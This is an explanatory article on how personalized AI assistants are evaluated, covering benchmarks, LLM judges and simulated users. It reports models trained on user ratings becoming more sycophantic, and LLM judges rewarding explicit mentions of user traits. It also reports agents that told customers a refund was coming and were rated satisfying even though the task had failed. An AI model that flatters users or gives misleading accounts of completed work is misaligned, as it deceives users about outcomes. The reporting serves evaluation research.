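Assistants increasingly act for their users, so benchmarks have something more definite to check. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates the iPhone of an invented person called Jordan Avery, with 26 apps. An agent receives a record of 3,051 past events in Jordan's life and 130 requests that leave something out.

In one task, Jordan asks the agent to book the usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent should work out which restaurant Jordan means from past reservations. It has to ask a simulated user for the time and the number of people, which the record can't show, and the simulated user answers only the question asked. An LLM judge then uses a rubric to check whether the agent made a reservation and got the restaurant, time and number of people right. The agent succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

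Ning and colleagues also score the agent's questions. Recall is the share of the necessary details that the agent asked for, and precision is the share of its questions that were necessary. On this task, an agent that asks which restaurant and what time, then books a table for two without asking how many people are coming, scores 0.5 on both.

The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out actions but completed 47.7% of the tasks correctly. It met 76% of the criteria that depended on the record and 51% of those that depended on asking the user. No agent asked for half of the necessary details. When Ning and colleagues added a separate step for clarifying the request, agents asked more and succeeded more often, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

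This test is stricter than those that look for a preference in a reply, because an agent that books a table at the wrong hour fails, however well it words its message. The benchmark also includes 10 tasks in which Jordan's habits have recently changed and 11 in which the request conflicts with them. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, the researchers edited the record until it was clear, so real histories are messier than Jordan's. The test ends with the booking, so it can't measure whether Jordan enjoyed the evening.

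The precision score also counts every question as a nuisance if the assistant could have found the answer itself, but some people would rather confirm the restaurant than risk the wrong one. MemPABench, the benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether assistants learn such differences. It covers 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as its tone, how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. Each preference can differ between work and private life, so each user has 28 settings.

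A simulated user might, for instance, let the assistant act alone at work but want to approve messages to family. The assistant gets a task that requires it to decide whether to ask first, and the user reacts in character to its choice without ever stating the preference. Over four simulated months, five events change the user's mind. For example, if the assistant sends a message too soon, the user might want to approve messages from then on. After 99 sessions with each user, test sessions check whether the assistant now picks the right setting.

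Memory systems that search past conversations did no better than no memory. A system that kept notes in files chose more accurately, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as a work preference in private life. Even when the assistant was given the right preference, its default behavior was hard to override.

The right answers in MemPABench come from the settings of four fictional users. Li, Chen and colleagues modelled these users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, inferred some of their settings from transcripts, and chose the rest themselves. They then disguised the characters so that a model could not rely on knowledge of the shows. The resulting users are consistent and distinctive, and their preferences change on schedule. Real people's preferences may be less stable between events, or harder to infer from their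 reactions.

### Ratings by the people who asked

For *BESPOKE*, real users volunteered their own chat and search histories, wrote questions with a description of what they needed to know, and then scored the answers and explained their scores. The PRISM dataset also collects real people's preferences, but it is mainly about values.

In one example, two people ask about the main differences between electric and hybrid cars. Their histories suggest that one is interested in the environment and the other in driving performance. One also wants a flowing explanation and the other a short list, so no single answer can be best for both. The volunteers themselves judged how well each answer served them. Current systems did well when someone spelled out the user's needs but struggled to infer them from the user's history.

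This comes closer than the other benchmarks to measuring a user's reaction, but a volunteer who has agreed to assess answers in detail reads them more carefully than someone in a hurry. A stored rating also applies only to the answer the volunteer read, so scoring a new assistant's answer requires predicting how the volunteer would have rated it. A high rating also doesn't show that the answer led anyone to buy the right car.

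### The case for the benchmarks

These tests are cheap and repeatable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues spent about $2 to generate the data for one invented person on one topic, and their multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. A developer can run the same questions after every change to an assistant, without exposing real people to a faulty version or reading their private messages.

Offline benchmarks are best at catching obvious failures, such as an assistant recommending prawns to someone who has mentioned a seafood allergy. A developer can recognize that kind of failure without a user study. Balepur and colleagues, who argue for testing with real users, still regard offline tests as "necessary but insufficient" checks.

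Passing a benchmark is weaker evidence than failing it, especially once developers train for the test. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that a small, 4-billion-parameter model could outperform GPT-5 after training to infer users' preferences from long conversations. The training may have made the model better at understanding people, or at recognizing how invented users reveal their preferences, and we can't tell which from a higher score on more invented users.

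Even a low score on a benchmark that rewards imitation may be only weak evidence that an assistant serves its user badly. An assistant that always wrote clearer subject lines than the nurse would do badly on LaMP, but she might be very happy with it.

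## LLM judges compared with people

More than half of the personalization papers that Balepur and colleagues surveyed used an LLM judge. How well these judges agree with people depends mostly on the task. They agree closely with people on whether an agent booked the right restaurant, but they are poor at predicting what a particular user will think of an answer personalized for them.

### What goes into the prompt

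A judge's prompt usually contains a user profile, the user's request, one or two answers, and scoring instructions. In a typical example, from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), the prompt presents a profile, a question and two answers, and asks which answer the user would most likely prefer. The judge replies with A or B and a number from 1 to 100 for its certainty. A number up to 20 means that the profile offers little or no evidence, and a number above 80 means that the profile is enough to decide. For the nurse, the profile might mention her shifts, her dumbbells and her knee, and A and B would be two training plans.

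Other judges receive a single answer and a rubric. A rubric for the nurse's plan might include "contains no jumping exercises". The iPrefBench judge receives a rubric along with the request, every action and screenshot from the agent's attempt, and the simulated user's hidden profile.

LLM judges also have biases unrelated to the user, such as favouring answers in certain positions or answers they generated. Dong and colleagues therefore shuffled the answers and removed any that the judge had generated.

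### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the nurse and an LLM judge each go through 100 stored facts about her and mark the ones that should affect her training plan (the figures are invented):

| | Judge: relevant | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse: relevant** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
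| **Nurse: not relevant** | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 66 facts. But if the judge had picked its 50 facts at random, the two would still have agreed on about 50: both would have marked 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the facts as relevant and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% as not relevant. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32

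A judge that marked nothing as relevant would agree with the nurse on more facts (80), but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 80%.

Kappa also falls when two raters use different thresholds. The nurse marked 20 facts and the judge marked 50, so they must disagree on at least 30, and their kappa can't exceed 0.40 even if the judge marked every fact she did. The judge marked 18 of her 20, so its main fault is that its threshold is too low.

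### Guessing what a stranger chose

Dong and colleagues tested their prompt on PRISM, in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers in their own conversations. The profiles listed facts such as age, country, education and religion. GPT-4, the best of four judges, picked the answer the person had scored higher 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without a profile, its accuracy was still 68.5%, so knowing something about the person added only about four percentage points. Most of the judge's success therefore came from recognizing the answer that most people would prefer.

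The judge did worse on American opinion surveys, where neither option is better written. It predicted 63.5% of people's answers with a profile and 57.5% without one. It scored 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts where the right answer often revealed details from the profile. For example, if a profile says that someone enjoys outdoor activities, the judge can tell which of two people wrote "I love hiking". Dong and colleagues doubt that this counts as personalization.

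These profiles contain little detail. Knowing about the nurse's knee would help a judge decide which plan suits her far more than knowing her age and marital status. A judge with access to an assistant's stored history might therefore do better than these figures suggest.

Dong and colleagues recommend relying on the cases where the judge is certain. On PRISM, GPT-4 was highly certain about 120 of 991 choices and got about 90% of them right. When it was given only the person's religion, it was still highly certain about 92 choices and got 88% of them right. They attribute this to large differences in quality between the answers. Keeping only the certain cases may therefore select those where almost everyone would choose the same answer and personalization matters least. The survey results are more encouraging. The number of highly certain predictions there fell from 480 to 10 when the judge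 was given only the person's religion.

People were about as accurate as GPT-4 when given the same task. Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the survey predictions to crowd workers, with three workers on each. The workers' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, and individual workers were right 59.6% of the time. Replacing GPT-4 with hired annotators would therefore not have fixed the low accuracy.

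### Three stages of personalization

More recent models have similar trouble. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. The paper divides personalization into three stages: extracting facts about the user from past chats, choosing the facts relevant to a new request, and using those facts in a reply. The same three annotators judged all three stages.

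Zhang and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.3 to extract facts about 47 real users from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 30 invented users from three benchmarks, including PrefEval and PersonaLens. The share of facts that annotators doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for the real users. More than half of the faulty facts were overgeneralizations. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another 16%, the model confused the task with the person, for example by crediting a user with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. Invented users pose fewer such problems because benchmark designers usually write these users' chats to reveal particular preferences.

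Zhang and colleagues also gave the five models the annotators' instructions and asked them to check the extracted facts. The models caught between 23% and 58% of the faulty ones. When the prompt described the common errors, GPT-5.4 caught 97%, but more than half of the facts it flagged were acceptable.

In the relevance stage, annotators and models judged 3,969 fact-request pairs. Average kappa was 0.43 between annotators, 0.60 between models, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%, largely because the models set a low bar for relevance, as in the kappa example. In a test on some of the requests, the models marked 82–98% of the facts that most annotators had marked, but more than 60% of the facts the models marked were ones that most annotators had not marked. One small model marked being "a creative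 individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, on the grounds that the answer could mention composing.

A developer who compared two of these judges would find good agreement and might wrongly conclude that both were right. Agreement between models with the same tendencies is only weak evidence that they are right.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which told both models and people to mark a fact as relevant if it would change the reply "in ANY way". The models may have applied this more literally than people did. But the annotators could see the models' votes, which may have pulled their answers towards the models' and made the gap look smaller. Agreement between the three annotators is probably higher than usual because Zhang and colleagues selected them from a larger pilot group partly for their consistency.

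In the final stage, each model wrote a generic reply and a personalized one using the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. Annotators and LLM judges then compared the two on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized replies as equal to or worse than the generic ones.

| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with people |
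|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every LLM judge scored the replies higher on average than the annotators did. Llama gave the highest scores, but its ranking of the replies was also the closest to the annotators', so inflated scores and poor ranking are separate faults. Inflated scores matter when a developer is deciding whether to add personalization. Llama's average suggests that it is clearly worth adding, while the annotators' average suggests that it barely is. Poor ranking matters when the developer is choosing between two personalized versions, and subtracting a constant from every score would not fix it.

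### Credit for mentioning a trait

One reason for the high scores is that some judges rate a reply higher when it shows that it is personalized. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to pick out replies that explicitly mention something about the user, such as by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Several of the open models rated these replies higher than the rest. People's ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to people, rating replies with an explicit mention 0.07 points lower, while Claude rated them 0.39 points lower.

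The models that mentioned traits most often in their own replies also tended, as judges, to reward such mentions most. The two rankings of the five models had a correlation of 0.90, meaning they differed only in the order of two adjacent models. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, five match a given ranking at least this well, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mention, because replies that mention a trait may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would add the mention to an existing reply and leave the rest unchanged.

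If the effect is real, a developer could raise her score without helping anyone. A stock running plan that opens with "As a nurse who works nights and has an injured knee" might beat the same plan without that sentence. If she tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, she will tend to select for such openings, even unintentionally. A judge like Claude could cause the opposite problem by discouraging mentions that users would find reassuring. People were also indifferent only on average, so some users may like being reminded of what the assistant knows while others find it intrusive.

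### Researchers rating their own results

Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated replies to other people's requests. Balepur and colleagues compared LLM judges with the intended users in a study of MyScholarQA, a research tool. The tool reads papers a researcher has chosen, writes a profile of the researcher's interests, and suggests "actions" for tailoring a report, such as adding a section on metrics. It then searches the literature and writes the report.

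MyScholarQA did well offline. Balepur and colleagues tested it on synthetic users built from the publications of real computer scientists, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Gemini rated 97% of the statements in the profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. MyScholarQA's reports also came first among six systems on three of five measures.

When the judge was given a user's profile, it preferred personalized actions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. The five participants in a preliminary study liked the two kinds about equally. That sample is too small for a precise comparison, but the difference is large. A plausible explanation is that the model writing the personalized actions had been told to fit them to the profile, and the judge was checking for much the same thing.

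The main study involved 21 computer scientists, who each brought five papers and three questions and spent 90 minutes using the tool and thinking aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their complaints included nine common faults that the offline metrics had missed:

- Profiles used the wrong technical terms, applied a feature of one paper to all of a researcher's work, presented a convention of the field as a personal trait, or drew a false contrast ("You are X, not Y").
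- Actions were too narrow or strayed from the question.
- Reports were too vague, had the wrong format, or ignored part of an action.

The metrics missed these faults partly because Balepur and colleagues had limited them to clear errors and left matters of taste for later. They therefore tested whether a judge could find the faults when told what to look for. For each fault, they matched every output that a participant had disliked with two that the same participant had liked, one chosen at random and one for its similar style. Four LLM judges received the same material as the participant, along with a definition of the fault and six examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which is right two-thirds of the time.

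This test is demanding because a judge that ranked the outputs in roughly the right order, but predicted dissatisfaction too often, could still score below two-thirds. Dividing the complaints by fault also makes each sample smaller. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might work better, although changing the number of examples made little difference. Even so, these results bear more directly on personalization than most, because the verdicts came from the people the outputs were for.

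### Where judges and people agree

The iPrefBench judge did much better. Human annotators marked 100 of the agents' attempts, and the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89). A second judge, from a different company, agreed with the first on 95.9% of the criteria across all the attempts. Each attempt had only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed, but criteria such as whether a booking is for four people at 7:30 leave little room for opinion. The judge also had the user's hidden preferences in its prompt, so it had to check the attempts against them rather than predict them.

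LLM judges can also do fairly well on questions of opinion. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), a language model played hotel and restaurant customers with various personalities, such as neurotic or disagreeable. Two LLM judges picked the conversation in each pair that the customer would find more satisfying. Two human annotators did the same for 175 pairs.

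The judges agreed with annotators 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.34), while the annotators agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19). Much of the disagreement concerned ties, which annotators declared in 22% of their ratings and the judges almost never declared. When nobody declared a tie, the judges agreed with annotators 76.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% between annotators. But the customers were language models, so the study shows that the judges could predict what observers would say about a simulated customer, without measuring whether any real customer was satisfied.

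Agreement between LLM judges and people can look higher when researchers check only the easier cases. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked graduate students and LLM judges to compare answers to coding problems from the viewpoint of a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original problems, students and judges agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. But the sample was small and included only comparisons on which at least two judges had already agreed.

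Itzhak and colleagues also rewrote the problems to suit each type of user. For beginners, this raised GPT-5.1's win rate against a smaller model from 3% to 77%. Students and judges agreed less often about answers to the rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive. The human check therefore supports the judges only on the original problems, while the most striking result came from the rewritten ones.

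### Disagreement between people as a ceiling

A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other because it is more consistent, even if it doesn't understand customers any better than they do. If each annotator independently picks the more popular of two conversations 80% of the time, two annotators agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A judge that always picks the more popular conversation agrees with each annotator on 80% of pairs.

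If two people choosing independently between two options agree a share *a* of the time, the highest average agreement any judge can reach with them is (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study, people agreed with each other 65.1% of the time, which gives a maximum of about 77%. Their LLM judges agreed with people 76.3% of the time, so they had almost no room for improvement.

The same reasoning gives a less favorable result for the judges in Zhang and colleagues' final stage. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.33 with one another. If the annotators are interchangeable, a fourth one should have a correlation of roughly 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would reach about 0.77. The best judges reached 0.36 to 0.38, slightly worse than another annotator would have done. Disagreement between people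 explains only part of the judges' shortfall.

### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

An LLM judge can match people's opinions almost perfectly and still mislead a developer if those opinions are about the wrong thing. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied customer-service agents for shops and airlines. Language models played customers with different temperaments, and an automatic check, based mainly on the company's database, determined whether each agent had done what the customer needed.

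Three people read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfying they were, without knowing the outcomes. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with one another, and two LLM judges' ratings had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with theirs. The judges' agreement with people was excellent by the usual standard for validation, but 23 of the 40 conversations that people rated as satisfying (57.5%) had ended in failure, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample.

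With 40 conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 73%. But across all 150 conversations, the correlation between satisfaction and success was slightly negative (−0.15), so a strong positive relationship is very unlikely. A message saying a refund is on its way reads the same whether or not the agent issued the refund.

Giving a judge better evidence helped. Bodhwani and colleagues gave another judge the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and told it to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. Agents failed in 40.2% of a larger set of conversations, but in only 20.0% of those this judge accepted. They failed in 32.7% of those accepted by a judge that saw only the conversation and rated satisfaction. The better-informed judge also ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their true success rates (rank correlation 0.94). But when two agents'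 success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, it favoured the worse one 31% of the time, so it would be less useful for choosing between similar agents.

Satisfaction also depended on the customer's temperament. Anxious customers got what they needed as often as sceptical ones, but the two groups' satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Differences in satisfaction between groups of users may therefore reflect their temperaments as much as the quality of the assistant.

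The human raters were outsiders reading simulated conversations. A real customer would notice that her refund had not arrived, so her rating a week later might be a much better guide to success than theirs.

### Whose verdict counts

The mixed results make more sense once we separate checkable criteria, other people's opinions and the user's own verdict.

| Comparison | What the judge decided | Whose verdict it was compared with | Result |
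|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether an agent met a concrete criterion | Annotators checking the same facts | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | How satisfying a conversation was | Outsiders | Correlation 0.83–0.85 |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | Which conversation a customer would prefer | Outsiders | Kappa 0.34 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a fact was relevant | Outsiders | Kappa 0.30 |
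| Zhang and colleagues | Whether personalization improved a reply | Outsiders | Correlation 0.11–0.38 |
| Dong and colleagues | Which chatbot answer a user preferred | The user | 73% correct (guessing: 50%) |
| Balepur and colleagues | Whether a user was satisfied | The user | No better than always guessing "liked" |

LLM judges are reliable on checkable criteria when they have the evidence. Their agreement with people other than the user varies widely, partly because those people agree with each other on some questions but not others. LLM judges predict the user's own verdict poorly, unless one answer is so much better that almost anyone would choose it. Differences in models, tasks and measures also affect these results, so the table doesn't prove that the type of verdict explains the whole pattern.

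An LLM judge can reach a high kappa with outside annotators by making similar guesses, even if it predicts poorly what users want. Dong and colleagues' crowd workers were wrong about more than a third of the survey answers, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have been wrong about the same answers.

The WildChat users never saw the replies, so Zhang and colleagues' 54.6% does not measure the share of users who would gain nothing from personalization. The true share could be higher or lower, because an outsider might miss why a reference to night shifts matters to the nurse, or might see nothing wrong with a reference to her health that she would find intrusive. Zhang and colleagues agree that users should ideally judge the replies themselves. Their results are strong evidence that LLM judges differ from human annotators, but weaker evidence that personalized replies fail users.

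The user isn't the best judge of everything, such as whether a plan is safe for her knee, and even her answer about whether she likes the plan is a noisy measure. At least one MyScholarQA participant avoided complex actions until he felt the tool had the basics right, so his choices partly reflected his trust in the tool. Users may also answer differently on another day. Dong and colleagues treat a user's own choice as always correct, but if the nurse would pick the same plan only 85% of the time when asked again, even a judge with a perfect model of her preferences would sometimes be scored as wrong.

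## Simulated users compared with real ones

An LLM judge only scores an assistant's answers, but a simulated user also writes the messages the assistant is answering. An unrealistic simulated user can therefore change both the answers and their scores. The best check is to compare simulated users with the real people they imitate, on the same systems and under the same conditions.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid 530 people to try models personalized with data those people had provided two years earlier. The participants were among the 1,500 contributors to PRISM, the dataset on which Dong and colleagues tested LLM judges. In 2023, they had scored chatbots' answers, described themselves and written a few sentences about how an AI should behave. The old data still seemed usable, since 92% of the returning participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 represented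 their preferences.

### Four models and a simulated twin

Each participant compared four versions of the open model Llama 3.1:

- The generic model had no extra training and no information about the user.
- The prompted model received a profile in its prompt. For some participants this contained only demographic facts such as age and employment, and for others it also included a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings.
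- The pooled model had further training on the preferences of PRISM participants as a group.
- The individually tuned model had similar training but also learned something separate about each person.

Participants did not know which model was which. They wrote an opening message, saw replies from all four models, and picked the reply they liked most and the one that felt most personalized. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Everyone did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

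Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. It received the person's demographics, self-description and statement about how an AI should behave, then ranked the same four models.

### How individual tuning works

The training data consist of prompts, each with an answer that someone preferred and one that they liked less. A standard method called direct preference optimization makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

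loss = −log σ(β(log r₁ − log r₂))

Here r₁ is the preferred answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original model, and r₂ is the same ratio for the other answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from the original. At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, then with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

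The pooled model learns from every pair in this way, regardless of whose preference it was. Individual tuning adds four steps:

1. Each person gets ten "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model reads as if they were words at the start of the prompt.
2. The software builds these tokens by mixing a set of shared components in proportions specific to that person. People with similar tastes can therefore benefit from each other's data.
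3. For each pair, training computes the loss once with the person's own tokens and once with a generic set. It then adjusts the model, the shared components and the person's proportions to reduce a weighted average of the two.
4. When the person comes back, the software looks up her tokens and puts them before her message. A newcomer gets the generic set.

The nurse's tokens might capture a preference for numbered steps that she has never stated. But she could not read or correct them the way she could a stored note about her knee.

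### What people preferred

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Average first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | | | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |

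Both tuned models beat the generic one, but tuning to the individual added little to tuning on everyone. The two tuned models differed by about 1.5 points out of 100 and ten cents a week, and people did not rank either one first significantly more often. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share more preferences than expected. The model tuned on everyone may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, if they came back with the same topics and style as two years before.

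The prompted model did worse than the generic one despite having a profile, and the length of its replies explains most of the gap. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which by itself would multiply its odds by about 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. By the same calculation, the tuned models' extra length would multiply their odds by 1.25, but the observed figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individually tuned one. Individual tuning therefore seems to have some advantage beyond length, and Kirk and colleagues also found one in regressions that controlled for length.

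This is weak evidence against the memory features of commercial assistants, because the models were small and nobody had optimized the prompts. The content of the profile may matter too. Prompts with only demographics averaged a rating of 52 and those with the fuller summary averaged 59, although Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between versions as minimal.

People were also poor at recognizing personalization. They picked the pooled model as the most personalized more often than the generic model (odds ratio 1.51), although neither had any information about them. They picked the prompted model, which had their profile, less often than the generic one (0.80). In 79% of cases, the reply they found most personalized was also the one they liked most. Asking users whether an answer "feels personalized" may therefore be a poor way to measure personalization.

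### Traits that people rewarded

Tuning changed the style of the models' replies as well as their length. GPT-5.4 rated the replies on several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity.

People rewarded all three traits, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. Each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.2 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these effects by how much each trait changed in the tuned models suggests that greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of their advantage, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. So most of what people rewarded was probably harmless, but a developer who trains on such ratings will get more flattery along with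 the useful detail. The conversations lasted only two minutes, so they can't show how that affects users over months.

People's ratings often didn't match their behaviour. The model someone rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases. But people's stated favourites matched the model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% for picking one of the four models at random. Behaviour isn't necessarily the better measure of preference, since someone with four chats open may write more to a model because its answer was confusing.

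### Right on average, wrong about the person

Kirk and colleagues tested the simulated twins in two ways. In one, the twin read the person's actual conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, the twin held its own conversations before ranking, as a simulated user normally would.

Averaged over everyone, both methods did extremely well. The estimated strengths of the four models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human results when twins read the real conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. Predictions for individual people were much worse:

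| Source of the ranking | Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | Named the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0 | 25% |
| Twin, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Twin, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row compares each person's ranking with their ratings from the same sitting, so it shows how consistent people are over a few minutes. They would probably be less consistent over several days, which makes this a high estimate of the upper limit on agreement.

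A better baseline than guessing ranks the models the same way for everybody, with the individually tuned model first, then the pooled, the generic and the prompted one. If people's full rankings followed the same odds as their first choices, this baseline would pick the right favourite about 33% of the time and reach a tau of about 0.22. The twins that held their own conversations did no better than this baseline. The twins that read the real conversations picked the right favourite more often, so they got some information from the profile or from what the person had written.

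A simulator can be right on average and nearly useless for individuals. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief training plan and 40% a detailed one. A simulator that predicts "brief" for a random 60% of users and "detailed" for the rest matches the overall split exactly. But it matches what an individual user prefers in only 52% of cases, 36% where both are "brief" (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% where both are "detailed" (0.4 × 0.4).

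If the developer used those answers to choose each user's plan, 52% of users would get the one they prefer, compared with 60% if she gave everyone the brief plan. A simulator that always answered "brief" would also match 60% of individuals, but its average would be badly wrong, with 100% of users preferring the brief plan instead of 60%.

The high correlation in *PRISM-X* is also weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only four models. Sorting them by the length of their first replies would give the same order, apart from the tie between the two tuned models. The twins rewarded length, specificity and sycophancy about as much as people did, which may have been enough to get the averages right. Tests with simulated users will therefore tend to repeat people's mistakes in rewarding long or flattering answers.

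### How the twins behaved

Some of the individual errors come from position bias. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so the bias cancelled out in the averages but added noise to each individual ranking. Repeating every comparison in several orders should reduce this noise.

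People brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration and recent news, while their simulated twins, given the same instructions, tended to choose safer topics such as universal basic income and remote work. The twins' messages were also much more like one another than people's were. This difference was largest when the topic was emotional wellbeing, where people's messages varied most.

GPT-5.4 rated people's messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and the twins' messages 2.3. The twins also flattered the assistant more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2 for people, and tended to repeat phrases from their profiles. The same four assistant models were, on average, more specific, more opinionated and more sycophantic with twins than with people.

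Flattery also developed differently in conversations with real users than in those with twins. When a real user became one point more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply tended to be 0.15 points more sycophantic, and the assistant's sycophancy had a weaker effect on the user's. When a twin became more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply tended to be slightly less so. These effects are small and based on an LLM's scores, but they suggest that simulated conversations could miss flattery that builds up between a real user and an assistant.

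GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a plain prompt. They say the results show the limits of a common method, not the best that simulation can do.

### Customers who cooperate too well

Simulated users are especially common in tests of agents because these tests require someone to play the customer. In the benchmark τ-bench, the simulated customer gets a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets a database and a set of company rules, and software checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

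In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulators made the agent's job easier. A person might ask for help with a return and wait for the agent to ask for details, while a simulator would often give a name, an email address and an order number at once. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages contained polite language, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to suggest another approach.

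The simulators also rated the agent too generously. Given the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and it overstated their willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The automatic check was also a poor substitute for the customer's opinion. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

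Zhou and colleagues scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled real people, combining six measures that covered behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models trained to imitate people or users scored between 47 and 67. In a small test, a prompt designed to correct the simulators' known faults made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more like people's but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

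The paid participants were not real customers, however, and their mistakes may explain some of the gap in success rates. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) blamed the user alone for 62% of failed τ-bench conversations with people and 40% of those with simulators. A participant who overlooks a line of the instructions will fail the automatic check however good the agent is. Real customers have no script to forget, so the gap between the agent's simulated and true success rates might be smaller than the gap Zhou and colleagues measured.

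### Errors that depend on who the user is

Seshadri and colleagues also found that an agent's measured success depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Someone who changed simulators between tests could easily mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

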